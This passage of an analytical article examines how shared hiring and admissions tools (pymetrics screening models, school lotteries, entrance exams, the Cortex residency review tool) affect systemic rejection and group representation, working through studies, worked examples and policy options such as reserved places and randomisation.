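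The study also applies a US rule to a worldwide set of jobs. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Some positions in the table may therefore fall outside US employment law.

Testing hundreds of positions produces false alarms even if there is no real bias. The researchers limited these with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which works as follows:

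1. For each position, calculate the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.
2. Rank the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Find the last position whose p-value is at most 0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of tests.
4. Count that position and all those ranked above it as significant.

On average, at most about 5% of the positions this procedure selects should be false alarms, or about four of the 82. Without the correction, the researchers would have counted 136 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, 75 against Asian applicants and 46 against Hispanic applicants. The correction reduces the count for Hispanic applicants to six, so the evidence of adverse impact against them is weak.

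Even after the correction, the test tends to overstate gaps, especially in positions with few applicants. It compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and the best group usually owes some of its lead to luck. However, the same test found adverse impact against White applicants in only four positions, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the results for Black and Asian applicants.

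### People rejected everywhere they applied

The records also show how often systemic rejections occurred. This part of the study covers only the 16% of applicants who applied to more than one position. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four, 10% failed the screen at all four. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4%, or about 21 people, failed at all ten.

Some people would be rejected from every position they applied to even if the models' decisions were independent. If three positions independently reject 30%, 40% and 60% of applicants, all three would reject 7.2% of the people who apply to them all (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6). Bommasani and colleagues make this calculation for the positions each person applied to and average the results to get their baseline of independence. The baseline accounts for some positions being stricter than others, so high rejection rates alone don't count as agreement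 between models.

The rate of systemic rejection was above the baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain. If every position rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, independent decisions would reject roughly 3.1% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and roughly 0.02% of people who applied to ten from all ten.

This excess has several possible causes. One is the reuse of stored game results. Another is that some people may be less suited to the jobs they choose, and good recruiters working separately would agree about them. The figures also count positions rather than employers, and with 555 models for 1,746 positions, some people may have faced the same model more than once at a single employer.

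Bommasani and colleagues do not break systemic rejection down by race, so the study can't show whether the models agreed more closely about one group than another. The right test is to compare each group's systemic rejection rate with that group's own baseline, which the researchers could calculate for applicants whose race is known. Comparing the groups' rates with each other wouldn't settle the question, because the groups have different pass rates. If the models agreed equally closely about everyone, and 10% of White applicants failed all four screens, about 14% of Black applicants would fail all four because each model rejects more of them.

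### What happens when people apply more widely

Because a pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same game results, the researchers could work out how people would have scored for jobs they never applied for. They chose 1,000 applicants at random, and pymetrics ran their stored results through 495 models. Only 939 of the applicants had usable results because the company's systems had changed over the years.

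None of the 939 people failed all 495 models. The person with the fewest recommendations passed 52, or 11%. But nobody applies for every job, so Bommasani and colleagues also simulated a narrower search. For each person, they listed the models that had assessed at least one of the same applicants as a model that person had faced. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's list and recorded how often all the drawn models rejected that person.

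The rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only with 25 models, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions were independent. The figure of 25 is uncertain, because 0.1% of 939 people is about one person. The simulation also combines models that pymetrics built over several years, many of which may not have been in use at the same time. Still, it suggests that people who apply widely usually pass at least one pymetrics model, although they need many more applications than they would if the decisions were independent. Passing a model only puts an applicant in the pool that a recruiter may look at.

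### The comparison with fictitious applicants

To find out whether systemic rejection is also common without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues used data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters. Between 2019 and 2021, Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large US companies and recorded whether the employer made contact within 30 days. Employers did so for about 24% of applications.

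In these data, independence fits well. Bommasani and colleagues count fictitious applicants who got no contact from any employer.

| Applications | Fictitious applicants | Expected with no contact | Actual with no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The differences go in both directions, and a test on all the data shows no significant departure from independence (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess agreement in the pymetrics data may be specific to systems where one provider assesses everyone.

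This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because the experiment gave employers very little reason to favor the same applicants. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, so an applicant who impresses one employer is more likely to impress the next. Kline and colleagues instead gave every fictitious applicant relevant work experience and assigned the details at random, so that differences in how often employers contacted them would reveal discrimination.

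The applicants were also fictitious. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as coming from the same applicant if they matched on name, race, sex, age group, degree, and any clubs and pronouns listed, so a single "applicant" could have different work histories in different applications. Kline and colleagues found no significant effect of individual names beyond the race and sex they signalled. Apart from the degree, this leaves group discrimination as the main reason employers would agree about an applicant, and its effect on these figures is tiny. If every employer had the average racial gap of 2.1 percentage points, the share of applicants with no contact from four employers would rise by about 0.04 points.

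The experiment also removed one way that shared screening software could have made employers agree. Where an employer required a personality test or other assessment, the researchers prepared answers that were certain to pass. In the pymetrics data, by contrast, the assessment determined the result. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often separate employers, with or without software, would reject the same real person.

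The study does offer some evidence on whether shared hiring platforms carry a shared racial bias. Of the 108 companies, 83 used an outside provider to host their application websites. The standard deviation of racial gaps in contact rates was 0.6 percentage points between these platforms and 1.9 between companies, so platforms account for roughly a tenth of the variance between companies. Kline and colleagues print 0.1%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. But a platform that hosts applications doesn't necessarily score them, and the prepared answers would have hidden any bias in the assessments.

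### How closely one vendor's models agree

The share of people who failed everywhere can be turned into a rough correlation between the models' scores. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result of the study. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, every position rejects 41.8% of applicants, and any two positions' scores have the same correlation, ρ. Each score then consists of a part Z that is common to all positions and a part specific to one of them:

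score = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × specific part.

All three quantities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a person fails if their score is below −0.207. Given Z, the specific parts are independent, so the chance of failing four times is the fourth power of the chance of failing once. Averaging this over all values of Z gives the share who fail everywhere.

| Correlation ρ | Fail four out of four | Fail ten out of ten |
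|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.20 | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.35 | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.64 | 18% | 10% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 41.8% |

The actual figure of 10% for four applications corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35. The 4% for ten applications would require a ρ of about 0.43, but it is based on only about 21 people and is also compatible with 0.35. For comparison, résumé ratings by language models from different companies had a correlation of 0.64 in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

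In Kumar and Vishnoi's model, the alignment weight and the correlation within each group are related by

ρ = γ/√(γ² + (1 − γ)²),

so a ρ of 0.35 corresponds to a γ of about 0.27. The estimate is sensitive to the rejection rate. If people who applied to four positions had faced an average rejection rate of 47% instead of 41.8%, ρ would be only about 0.22.

The simulation also suggests a lower ρ. Its baseline falls below 0.1% at ten models, which implies an average rejection rate of 46% to 50%. At those rates, needing 25 models corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2, or a γ of about 0.17. The worst individual result is consistent with this. If ρ were 0.35, the person who did worst out of 939 would typically pass fewer than ten of the 495 models, but that person passed 52. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulation drew distinct models, whereas real applicants may have faced the same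 model twice. Real applicants also tend to apply for similar jobs, whose models may be more alike.

On either estimate, employers that share a vendor but have their own models are far from perfect agreement. The likely effect on representation is also small. The pooled gap between Black and White applicants corresponds to a discount of about 12% if scores are spread evenly, close to the 15% in the earlier example with 400 places for 2,000 people. In that example, R is 0.22 when the institutions judge unrelated qualities. It rises to 0.23 with a γ of 0.17 and 0.27 with a γ of 0.27, compared with 0.51 under full agreement. Even this small gain depends on assuming that the two employers' judgments were unrelated before they bought the tool, that both discounted the group equally, and that they agreed as much about one group as about the other.

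### Why the records can't give the representation ratio

The value of R among these employers could be quite different, because R depends on who gets a job and the records stop at the recommendation. About 1,400 people pass the screen for an average position, given 2,404 applications and a pass rate of 58.2%. Recruiters then choose among them, perhaps with other software, and could narrow or widen the gaps between groups. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's advice improved hiring, and one in which people's decisions became more discriminatory when they used an algorithm.

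The low pass mark also means that the share of applicants who fail everywhere depends on how often the models place the same people in the bottom 42%, but jobs go to people near the top. Agreement could be high for weak candidates and much lower for strong ones, or the reverse. The estimate above uses a normal distribution, which assumes a particular relationship between the two.

The number of failed screens also does not show how many people went without work. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when there are places to fill, rejection by one employer need not mean rejection by all. The records contain only applications to pymetrics clients, so someone who failed every screen may have found a job at an employer that used another tool or none.

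The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't tell whether the models rejected the same people by making the same mistakes or by correctly identifying the same weaknesses. The finding of adverse impact doesn't depend on such a measure. But adverse impact doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need and that no alternative with less adverse impact would serve it as well.

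Finally, the records don't show what the same employers would have done without pymetrics. Stanford HAI says the tools "increase racial bias", but the study has no earlier period or comparison group that could show an increase. A tool with a gap of six percentage points could have replaced recruiters who were more biased, less biased or biased against a different group. To measure the change, researchers would need records of applicants and hires from before and after employers adopted the tool. Ideally, the employers would have adopted it at different dates, so that researchers could separate its effect from changes in the job market.

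## Admissions and residency matches that share tests, lotteries or tools

Many city school systems and the US residency match run deferred acceptance directly. Institutions in these markets shared ways of ranking applicants long before AI tools existed. Schools can share a lottery, colleges can share an entrance exam, and residency programmes can now share software that summarises applications.

### One lottery number or several

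City schools often leave some pupils tied. They may give priority to siblings or neighbours and rank everyone else equally. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes two common ways to break the ties. Each pupil draws either one lottery number that counts at every school (single tie-breaking) or a separate number for each school (multiple tie-breaking). A fair lottery favours no group, so switching methods changes only how closely the schools' rankings agree.

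If schools have no priorities, a common lottery turns deferred acceptance into what *Credibility in school choice* (2026) calls serial dictatorship, in which pupils choose in the order of their lottery numbers. With separate lotteries, a pupil rejected by one school may have a better lottery number at the next and displace someone there. The displaced pupil then applies elsewhere and may displace a third. These chains leave many pupils at schools they ranked low.

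The difference between common and separate lotteries in how many pupils get their first choice grows with the number of schools. Suppose a city has places for 95% of its pupils, all schools are equally large and popular, and every pupil lists every school. In a common lottery, as under monoculture in Peng and Garg's model, everyone who gets a place gets their first choice. In separate lotteries, a pupil misses each school's cutoff with probability P, and goes without a place only by missing all n cutoffs, which has probability Pⁿ. Setting Pⁿ to 0.05 gives P, and a share 1 − P of pupils get their first choice.

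| Number of schools | First choice, common lottery | First choice, separate lotteries | Unassigned in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 78% | 5% |
| 10 | 95% | 26% | 5% |
| 50 | 95% | 6% | 5% |

This fits a theorem by Ashlagi, Nikzad and Romm, which *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* restates. If preferences are random and there are about as many pupils as seats, then as the market grows, the share of pupils who get one of their top few choices approaches zero under separate lotteries but not under a common one. The table is an extreme case. A chain ends when a displaced pupil reaches a school with spare places, so the difference between the two kinds of lottery is smaller in a city with many such schools.

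Cities also limit how many schools a pupil can list. According to *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (2026), the limit is 12 in Washington, 20 in Chicago, and was 12 in New York before 2024. When lists are short, the type of lottery can change how many pupils go unassigned. In a hypothetical city, schools A and B have 300 places each and school C has 600. There are 1,200 pupils, and each lists two schools. Half put A first and half put B first. In each group, half put the other popular school second and the rest put C second.

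With a common lottery, 600 pupils compete for 300 places at each popular school, and the cutoff is 0.5. With separate lotteries, pupils who miss out on one popular school can still get into the other. The cutoff P then solves P² + P = 1, which gives P ≈ 0.618.

| | Common lottery | Separate lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 600 | 458 |
| Second choice | 300 | 513 |
| Unassigned | 300 | 229 |
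| Places at A and B for pupils who listed both | 300 | 371 |
| Places at A and B for pupils who listed only one | 300 | 229 |

The common lottery leaves 71 more pupils unassigned because a pupil whose number is too low for one popular school gains nothing by listing a second. It also moves 71 places at popular schools to pupils who listed only one such school. If disadvantaged families tend to list fewer popular schools, a common lottery raises their share of those places, just as a shared score helps applicants who send fewer applications in Peng and Garg's model.

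If two groups list schools in the same way, the choice of lottery may not affect their representation. In the earlier market with 400 places and two groups of 1,000, suppose 100 members of group 1 have a sibling priority that guarantees them a place. The other 1,900 applicants share the remaining 300 places at equal odds, so under either lottery group 1 gets 242 places and group 2 gets 158, a gap due entirely to the priority.

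The older theorems on lotteries treat pupils as one population. Castera and colleagues extend them to several groups and show that a city could narrow a gap between groups by giving the worse-off group less correlated lottery numbers. This may be hard to defend, because the city would openly be giving some children more independent draws than others.

### An entrance exam as a shared evaluator

A common entrance exam, like a common lottery, gives colleges a shared ordering of applicants, but the order depends on marks instead of chance. The marks may reflect ability, but they may also understate one group's ability. When colleges adopt or drop such an exam, they therefore change both how closely their rankings agree and how much they undervalue that group's applicants.

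Suppose that in the two-college market the colleges' own scores are unrelated and both discount group 2 by a factor β. A member of group 1 then misses both cutoffs with probability P², and a member of group 2 with probability P²/β². If both colleges instead use one exam that discounts group 2 by a factor b, these probabilities are P and P/b. Because the total number of places is fixed, the ratio between the two groups' probabilities determines how the places are divided. That ratio is 1/β² with separate scores and 1/b with one exam, so two unrelated assessments that each discount group 2 by β give it as many places as one exam that discounts it by β².

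With a β of 0.85, β² is about 0.72, so a common exam could discount group 2 by up to 28% before the group did worse than under two unrelated assessments with a 15% discount. The exact figure depends on scores being evenly spread, but the example shows that a more biased exam can still leave a group with more places.

The next table follows two invented changes in which colleges drop an exam and use their own assessments.

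| Group 2's places | Exam discounts 10%, colleges discount 15% | Exam discounts 30%, colleges discount 10% |
|---|---|---|
| With the common exam | 158 | 59 |
| With the colleges' assessments, if they agree perfectly | 135 | 158 |
| With the colleges' assessments, if they are unrelated | 71 | 116 |

If the colleges' assessments are unrelated, group 2 loses 87 places in the first case and gains 57 in the second. The gain of 57 is the net result of 99 places added by the smaller discount and 42 lost because the assessments no longer agree.

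The number of lost places attributed to each change depends on which change comes first. In the first case, if the discount changes first, the larger discount accounts for 23 lost places and the loss of agreement for 64. If agreement changes first, the figures are 45 and 42. Bias does more damage when colleges judge separately, because an undervalued applicant faces the discount in two contests. A study that compares only a group's share of places before and after a reform can't separate the two effects. Real assessments would fall between the last two rows, because colleges still read the same school records. If an exam becomes optional, agreement may fall more for one group than for another.

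The residency match lost a shared numerical score in 2022, when Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam became pass/fail. Programmes had used the scores to screen applicants. *Education Research*, a study of neurology programme directors, reports that directors now rely more on qualitative material, such as medical schools' written evaluations, whose wording and detail vary between schools. As a result, programmes probably agree less about applicants than they did before.

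*Considerations for the equitable selection of thoracic surgery residents and fellows* suggests that the loss of standard measures may make it harder for qualified graduates of foreign medical schools to get places. The model predicts this for a group that every programme undervalues. But foreign graduates may also have lost their best way to show they were as good as US graduates, which would amount to a larger discount. Their match rate alone couldn't distinguish these explanations.

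### Cortex in the residency match

Applicants to US residency programmes send their documents through ERAS, a service run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). In July 2025 the AAMC began giving every programme that uses ERAS free access to Cortex, an application-review tool from the company Thalamus.

Programmes had free access to Cortex, but estimates of how many used it differ. In October 2025, early in the 2025–26 cycle, Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) reported that about 10% of programmes had "evaluated and selected applicants using Cortex". According to Futurism, the company also told Wired that about 1,500 programmes were using the tool. GradPilot's *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants* (2026), a list compiled by a company that reviews application essays, gives the same number for the first cycle and says this was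 about 30% of programmes. More programmes may have started using Cortex as the season went on, or the larger figure may include lighter use.

Access is still free for 2026–27, but there is no public count of users. The AAMC reports that more than 90% of programmes used Thalamus in the 2025–26 cycle, but that figure is for a different product, which manages interviews.

Cortex reads grades from scanned transcripts and shows how each grade compares with others at the same school and at other schools. This is useful because schools grade very differently. According to Thalamus, among schools that award honours in core clinical placements, the share of students who receive them ranges from 5% to 99.9%. Cortex also reads personal statements and marks applicants who seem interested in an academic career. It does not rank applicants, and the AAMC states that Thalamus does not use AI to score, filter,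 sort or reject them.

Programmes make those decisions themselves. Ahmed, Krane and colleagues explain in *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (2026) that each programme builds its own scorecard, its reviewers fill it in, and Cortex combines their scores. A Thalamus presentation (2026) for the current cycle also lists filters and keyword tools. The company said in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) that programmes cannot filter or sort applicants by the extracted grades.

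Two programmes that use Cortex therefore share some of their information but not a score. They see the same percentile for an applicant's surgery grade but can weight it differently. Sharing the percentile probably makes them agree somewhat more, because their reviewers no longer have to guess separately how strictly an unfamiliar school grades. The increase should be much smaller than if both used the same model to rank applicants.

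The *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026) of OPDA, an organisation of residency programme directors' associations, describes a tool that Thalamus is developing to let programmes set weights for academic record, research, experience and demographics. The tool would show how different weights would have changed earlier selections and include a dashboard on bias. If many programmes settled on similar weights, their rankings would become more alike. The AAMC is separately researching predictions of where applicants will get interviews. These predictions might help programmes decide which applications to read closely.

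### The wrong grades in Cortex

Early in the 2025–26 cycle, users found that Cortex displayed some grades incorrectly. Thalamus blamed its text-recognition software, which had trouble with poor-quality or misaligned scans. The original transcripts were still available and correct. By mid-October the company counted ten reported inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer enquiries, and said that reviewers had found the correct grade in every case.

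Ten reports don't give an error rate, because applicants, who were best able to spot mistakes, couldn't see their extracted grades that season. Thalamus also claimed accuracy above 99.3%, but only after improving the system. Even at that rate, an applicant with seven grades would have about a 5% chance of at least one error if errors were unrelated. But a transcript format that the software reads badly probably causes several errors for the same person, so fewer applicants would be affected, but more seriously. An editorial in the journal *Laryngoscope*, quoted by Futurism, described "persistent errors" that could harm applicants.

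To fix the problem, Thalamus ran the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models and compared the results. Agreement between the models is weak evidence of accuracy, because language models often make the same mistakes. The company's comparison with about 20,000 validated grades was a stronger check. By April 2026, Cortex withheld a grade when the transcript and the school's written evaluation disagreed. Thalamus said they disagreed for about 0.6% of applicants.

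A wrong grade in Cortex is a shared error because every programme that uses the tool sees it. In the 2025 match, 36 thoracic surgery programmes offered places to students straight from medical school. They received an average of 148 applications each from a pool of more than 225 applicants, so the average applicant applied to at most 24 programmes. If 30% of those 24 used Cortex, about seven would see the same mistake. The mistake would affect the match only if reviewers relied on the extracted grade without opening the transcript. Thalamus says there is no evidence that any interview decision changed, but no outside researcher has tested this.

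### AI readers at medical schools

A few medical schools use AI that comes closer to making a decision. According to GradPilot, New York University's Grossman School of Medicine trained a model on 14,555 past applications and the decisions of 99 faculty members to sort applicants into those to invite, hold or reject. In a randomised trial in 2019 with about 3,700 applications, the model and the faculty recommended interviews at similar overall rates, but this doesn't show whether the model treated each group as the faculty did.

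The Zucker School of Medicine in New York State built its own model, which reads applications first and sends uncertain cases to people. It narrows about 5,000 applications a year to 1,500 to 2,000 for the committee. Zucker removes names, birthplaces and photos beforehand, but researchers still found that African American applicants were somewhat less likely to be invited. They warned that making reviewers more consistent doesn't remove systemic bias and might increase it.

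These two schools each trained a model on their own decisions, so the models may agree no more than the admissions committees did. A tool from Liaison, which runs application services for many health professions, is closer to a shared evaluator. GradPilot reports that in March 2026 Liaison launched a feature that calculates a predictive "holistic score" for each applicant. GradPilot doesn't say whether every school sees the same score or Liaison fits a separate model to each school's past decisions. A shared score could increase agreement a great deal, but separate models may be more like the pymetrics models, which agreed only moderately.

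GradPilot also cites a 2024 comparison that shows how much a tool could change who gets selected. An AI and a residency programme director agreed on only 7.3% of selections. The AI favoured applicants with higher scores and more publications, those who needed no visa, and White and Hispanic applicants. If many programmes followed such a tool, their selections would agree more closely and favour the same kinds of applicants. But the comparison involved only one director, and other directors might also have disagreed with that person.

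### What a before-and-after study would need

No published study has measured group representation before and after institutions in a match adopted a shared AI tool. For Cortex, most of the necessary data probably exist, but different organisations hold them. A study would need:

- the rank lists of applicants and programmes, which would let researchers rerun the match
- applications and interview offers, because programmes mostly rank people they have interviewed and Cortex affects the earlier stage
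- the date when each programme started using Cortex, and which features it used
- each applicant's group, recorded in the same way every year.

Researchers could then measure how closely programmes agree about members of each group, separately from how highly each programme rates the group on average. They could rerun the match with agreement returned to its level before adoption, while keeping each programme's average treatment of the groups as it was after adoption. The difference in R between this simulation and the real match would be the part due to agreement.

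Programmes adopted Cortex at different times, which helps researchers study its effects. Some bought it after its launch in 2020, others joined Thalamus and the AAMC's pilot in the 2024–25 cycle, and the rest got free access in 2025. However, programmes chose when to adopt it, and early users may have had more applications or a stronger interest in diversity. The end of numerical Step 1 scores in 2022 also changed selection, so researchers would need to compare programmes within the same year.

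They would also have to study each specialty separately. According to the AAMC, the 2026 match had 44,344 positions for 48,050 applicants with rank lists, enough for about 92% of them. At that rate, in the model with one shared score and two equal groups, a 15% discount would lower R only to 0.99. In thoracic surgery, where 24% of applicants matched, the same discount would lower it to 0.59. Figures for the whole match could therefore look almost equal while a group lost a large share of the places in the most competitive specialties.

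## What reserved places, less bias, more agreement and better audits would each do

In Kumar and Vishnoi's running example, two institutions have 200 places each for two groups of 1,000 people, and both discount group 2's scores by 15%. With an alignment weight of 0.4, group 2 gets 99 of the 400 places. Several changes would raise that number by very different amounts.

| Change | Group 2's places | Of these, at Institution 1 | R | Average value at Institution 2 |
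|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 27 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Raise the alignment weight to 0.64 | 116 | 27 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Raise the alignment weight to 1 | 135 | 27 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Cut the discount to 8.9% | 142 | 58 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Reserve half of each institution's places for each group | 200 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The last column is the average true value to Institution 2 of the people it admits. True value is 40% first attribute and 60% second attribute, without the discount. Cutting the discount to 8.9% gives group 2 more places than perfect agreement does. It also gets more of group 2 into the institution everyone prefers, which agreement can't do.

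### Reserved places

With reserved places, each institution sets aside places for each group in proportion to the group's size and fills them separately. Celis and colleagues showed that this gives equal representation when all institutions use one ranking, and Kumar and Vishnoi write that the result extends to any β and γ. Members of group 2 compete only with each other, so a discount that applies equally to all of them no longer changes anyone's position.

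Whether reserved places raise or lower the average ability of the people Institution 1 admits depends on the reason for the discount. If it is pure prejudice, the average rises from 0.92 to 0.95, because strong members of group 2 replace weaker members of group 1. If the lower scores reflect a real difference, for instance because group 2 went to worse schools, the average falls from 0.90 to 0.88. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which is true. In either case, 101 members of group 1 lose places they would otherwise have had, and they may object that they did nothing to cause the bias.

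Both institutions also have to take part.

| Alignment weight | Group 2's places with no reserve | With a reserve at Institution 1 only | With a reserve at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 135 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 147 | 200 |
| 1 | 135 | 135 | 200 |

If the institutions use identical rankings, a reserve at Institution 1 alone moves 73 members of group 2 up from Institution 2 and 73 members of group 1 down to it, so group 2 gains no places overall. An employer that reserves places for a group while sharing a tool with its rivals may therefore hire more people from that group without changing how many people in the group find work.

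A badly designed reserve can leave a group with fewer places than it would have had without one. If Institution 2 alone split its places equally, group 2 would get 127 places at every alignment weight, eight fewer than it would get under full agreement with no reserve. A guaranteed minimum avoids this problem.

US law rules out most reserves based on race. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. In the example, Institution 1's recorded cutoffs would differ by group, at 0.9 for group 1 and 0.765 for group 2. However, in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let an employer reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, as a temporary remedy in trades that had long excluded them. The present Court seems unlikely to extend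 that ruling.

In admissions, the US Supreme Court rejected fixed racial quotas in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which ended the practice at most US colleges. Neither decision forbids reserving places by family income or neighbourhood. Indian law requires public engineering colleges to reserve places for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes.

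### Planning for less bias or more agreement

Kumar and Vishnoi also offer a planning method for changing the evaluations themselves. A planner estimates the current β and γ, sets a target for the normalised representation ratio N, and works out which combinations of β and γ just reach it. These combinations form the Pareto frontier, a curve where relaxing the requirement on one parameter means tightening it on the other.

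The example starts at N = 0.64, and the target is 0.8. Three points on the frontier are:

| Discount | Alignment weight | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 12% | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 8.9% | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Kumar and Vishnoi conclude that "modest improvements" in either agreement or bias are enough. They are enough for N to reach the target of 0.8, but at all three points group 2 still gets places at no more than about half the rate of group 1. The target resembles the four-fifths rule, but N compares R only with R's value under full agreement, so N can be high even in a very biased market.

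A planner who wants R itself to reach 0.8 has to remove much more of the bias. With identical rankings and c at 0.2, R is (β − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6β), which reaches 0.8 when β is about 0.946, so the discount can be at most 5.4%. That limit falls to 3.5% with an alignment weight of 0.4, and to 2.7% if the institutions judge unrelated qualities. More agreement therefore allows a larger discount, but at a discount of 15% R stays below 0.8 even with identical rankings.

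The method also needs good estimates. Kumar and Vishnoi recover β from Institution 1's cutoff with the formula

β = s₁/(2 − c − s₁).

An error of 0.02 in the cutoff, such as 0.847 instead of 0.827, changes the formula's result from 0.85 to 0.89 and the estimated discount from 15% to 11%. The formula also assumes that both groups have equal ability and that scores are evenly spread. If group 2's scores are lower for another reason, the estimate of bias includes that difference.

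To estimate γ, the planner finds the value at which the model reproduces the observed R. If something else lowers R, such as a larger discount at Institution 2 or closer agreement about group 2 than about group 1, the planner will attribute the effect to poor agreement. A planner who has the scores could avoid this problem by measuring the agreement within each group directly.

Reducing a known bias is harder in practice than in the model. Dividing group 2's scores by 0.85 would undo the discount, but Title VII also forbids adjusting test scores by race or sex. An employer has to change the test instead, for example by hiding names, using structured marking guides or dropping measurements that disadvantage one group. The vendor pymetrics changed its measurements in this way, but many positions still showed adverse impact.

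### Raising agreement with a shared model

Kumar and Vishnoi suggest that institutions could raise γ with standardised models, shared training data or common score sheets. The effect on Institution 2 depends on why the institutions disagreed. If it really values the second attribute, full agreement lowers the average value of the people it admits from 0.80 to 0.64, while an alignment weight of only 0.64 lowers that average by about 1%. If the second attribute is just noise, Institution 2 gains from full agreement, because the average first attribute of the people it admits rises from 0.69 to 0.86.

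Kumar and Vishnoi also calculate Institution 2's total recorded score, which falls and then rises as γ increases. That total is a poor measure of the loss because the formula for the score changes with γ.

The more serious objection is that a shared model may change the bias as well as the agreement. Suppose a common tool raises the alignment weight from 0.4 to 0.64 but also raises the discount from 15% to 18%. Group 2 is then back at about 99 places. If the tool brings perfect agreement, the group loses once the discount exceeds about 22%. A small increase in bias can cancel the benefit of a moderate increase in agreement, and the employers may not notice, since they would see only that their rankings now match.

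Kumar and Vishnoi also analyse institutions with different discounts and find that agreement still helps, because the less biased institution can admit people whom the other narrowly rejects. But their analysis holds each institution's discount fixed as agreement rises, whereas two employers that adopt the same model would normally share its discount. The advice to raise agreement is therefore sound only if someone has first measured the shared model's bias and found it no worse than that of the screening it replaces.

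Sharing a model may also reduce competition for workers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that employers are not allowed to collude on wages, and that when rivals pool their data in one vendor's algorithms, the effect could be similar to collusion.

### Choosing at random

Some critics of monoculture want employers to leave part of the decision to chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on the philosopher John Broome's view of lotteries, which is that a person with a claim to a scarce good should get at least a chance of it, even if someone else ends up with it. They add that if many decision-makers keep choosing the same candidates, none of them learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

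Employers could randomise over applicants or over algorithms, and the two have opposite effects on a group that every algorithm undervalues.

In the example with identical rankings, group 2 gets 135 of the 400 places. If the institutions instead treat the top 800 scorers as eligible and fill all 400 places by lottery, each eligible person has a 50% chance. About 449 of them come from group 1 and 351 from group 2, so group 2 gets about 176 places, and R rises from 0.51 to 0.78. The discount reduces group 2's share most near the top of the ranking, and the lottery ignores differences in rank there. Group 2 gets the same number of places whether the institutions share one draw or hold separate ones.

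The lottery lowers the average ability of the people admitted from 0.89 to 0.80, and the best applicant in the market has a 50% chance of getting nothing. A weighted lottery, with better odds for higher scores, would reduce both this loss of quality and the gain for group 2. A qualified person whom the tool ranks just outside the top 400 now has a real chance, but someone it ranks below the top 800 still has none.

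Creel and Hellman propose instead that each employer pick at random among several equally accurate models. This helps people whom only some of the models misjudge. But if every model discounts group 2 by 15%, the only change for the group is that the employers agree less. In Kumar and Vishnoi's model, R would then fall from 0.51 towards 0.22, the value for unrelated scores. If the models have different biases, the outcome depends on which groups each one undervalues.

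A more targeted option is to favour applicants the employer knows little about. The Upper Confidence Bound method ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate of their quality, which gives a larger boost to those whose estimates are more uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li and colleagues that compared hiring algorithms on interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. In that study, the method selected a more diverse set of candidates than algorithms that ranked people by estimated quality alone, because the estimates were more uncertain for candidates from minority backgrounds.

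Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture may be that it fails to explore. In their simulation, 1,000 people took turns choosing whichever of two options had the better average record so far. Society more often ended up misjudging which option was better when everyone shared the same records than when separate groups kept their own. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared tool would use an optimistic method, which would try uncertain candidates, because each employer would bear the cost of trying them while much of the benefit would go to later employers.

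### Combining several algorithms

Hedden and Raghavan propose reducing the errors of a shared tool with an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of several others. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, with errors of 0.5 in each firm's estimate. In one version firms hired in turn, and in the other a stable matching assigned candidates to firms with ten jobs each. In both, firms that shared the average of all the estimates hired the best candidates. Firms that each used their own estimate did almost as well, and firms that shared a single unaveraged estimate did worst.

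An ensemble gives all employers the same ranking, as a shared tool does, but reduces errors about individuals. The reduction depends on how different the algorithms are. Averaging ten estimates with unrelated errors cuts the typical error from 0.5 to 0.16. If the errors have a correlation of 0.65, as Kim and colleagues estimated for pairs of language models, averaging cuts it only to 0.41. That correlation is probably too high, but an ensemble of similar language models would still be far less useful than in the simulation.

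The number of biased algorithms affects group representation. Suppose ten algorithms would agree on each person's score, except that some lower group 2's scores by 15%.

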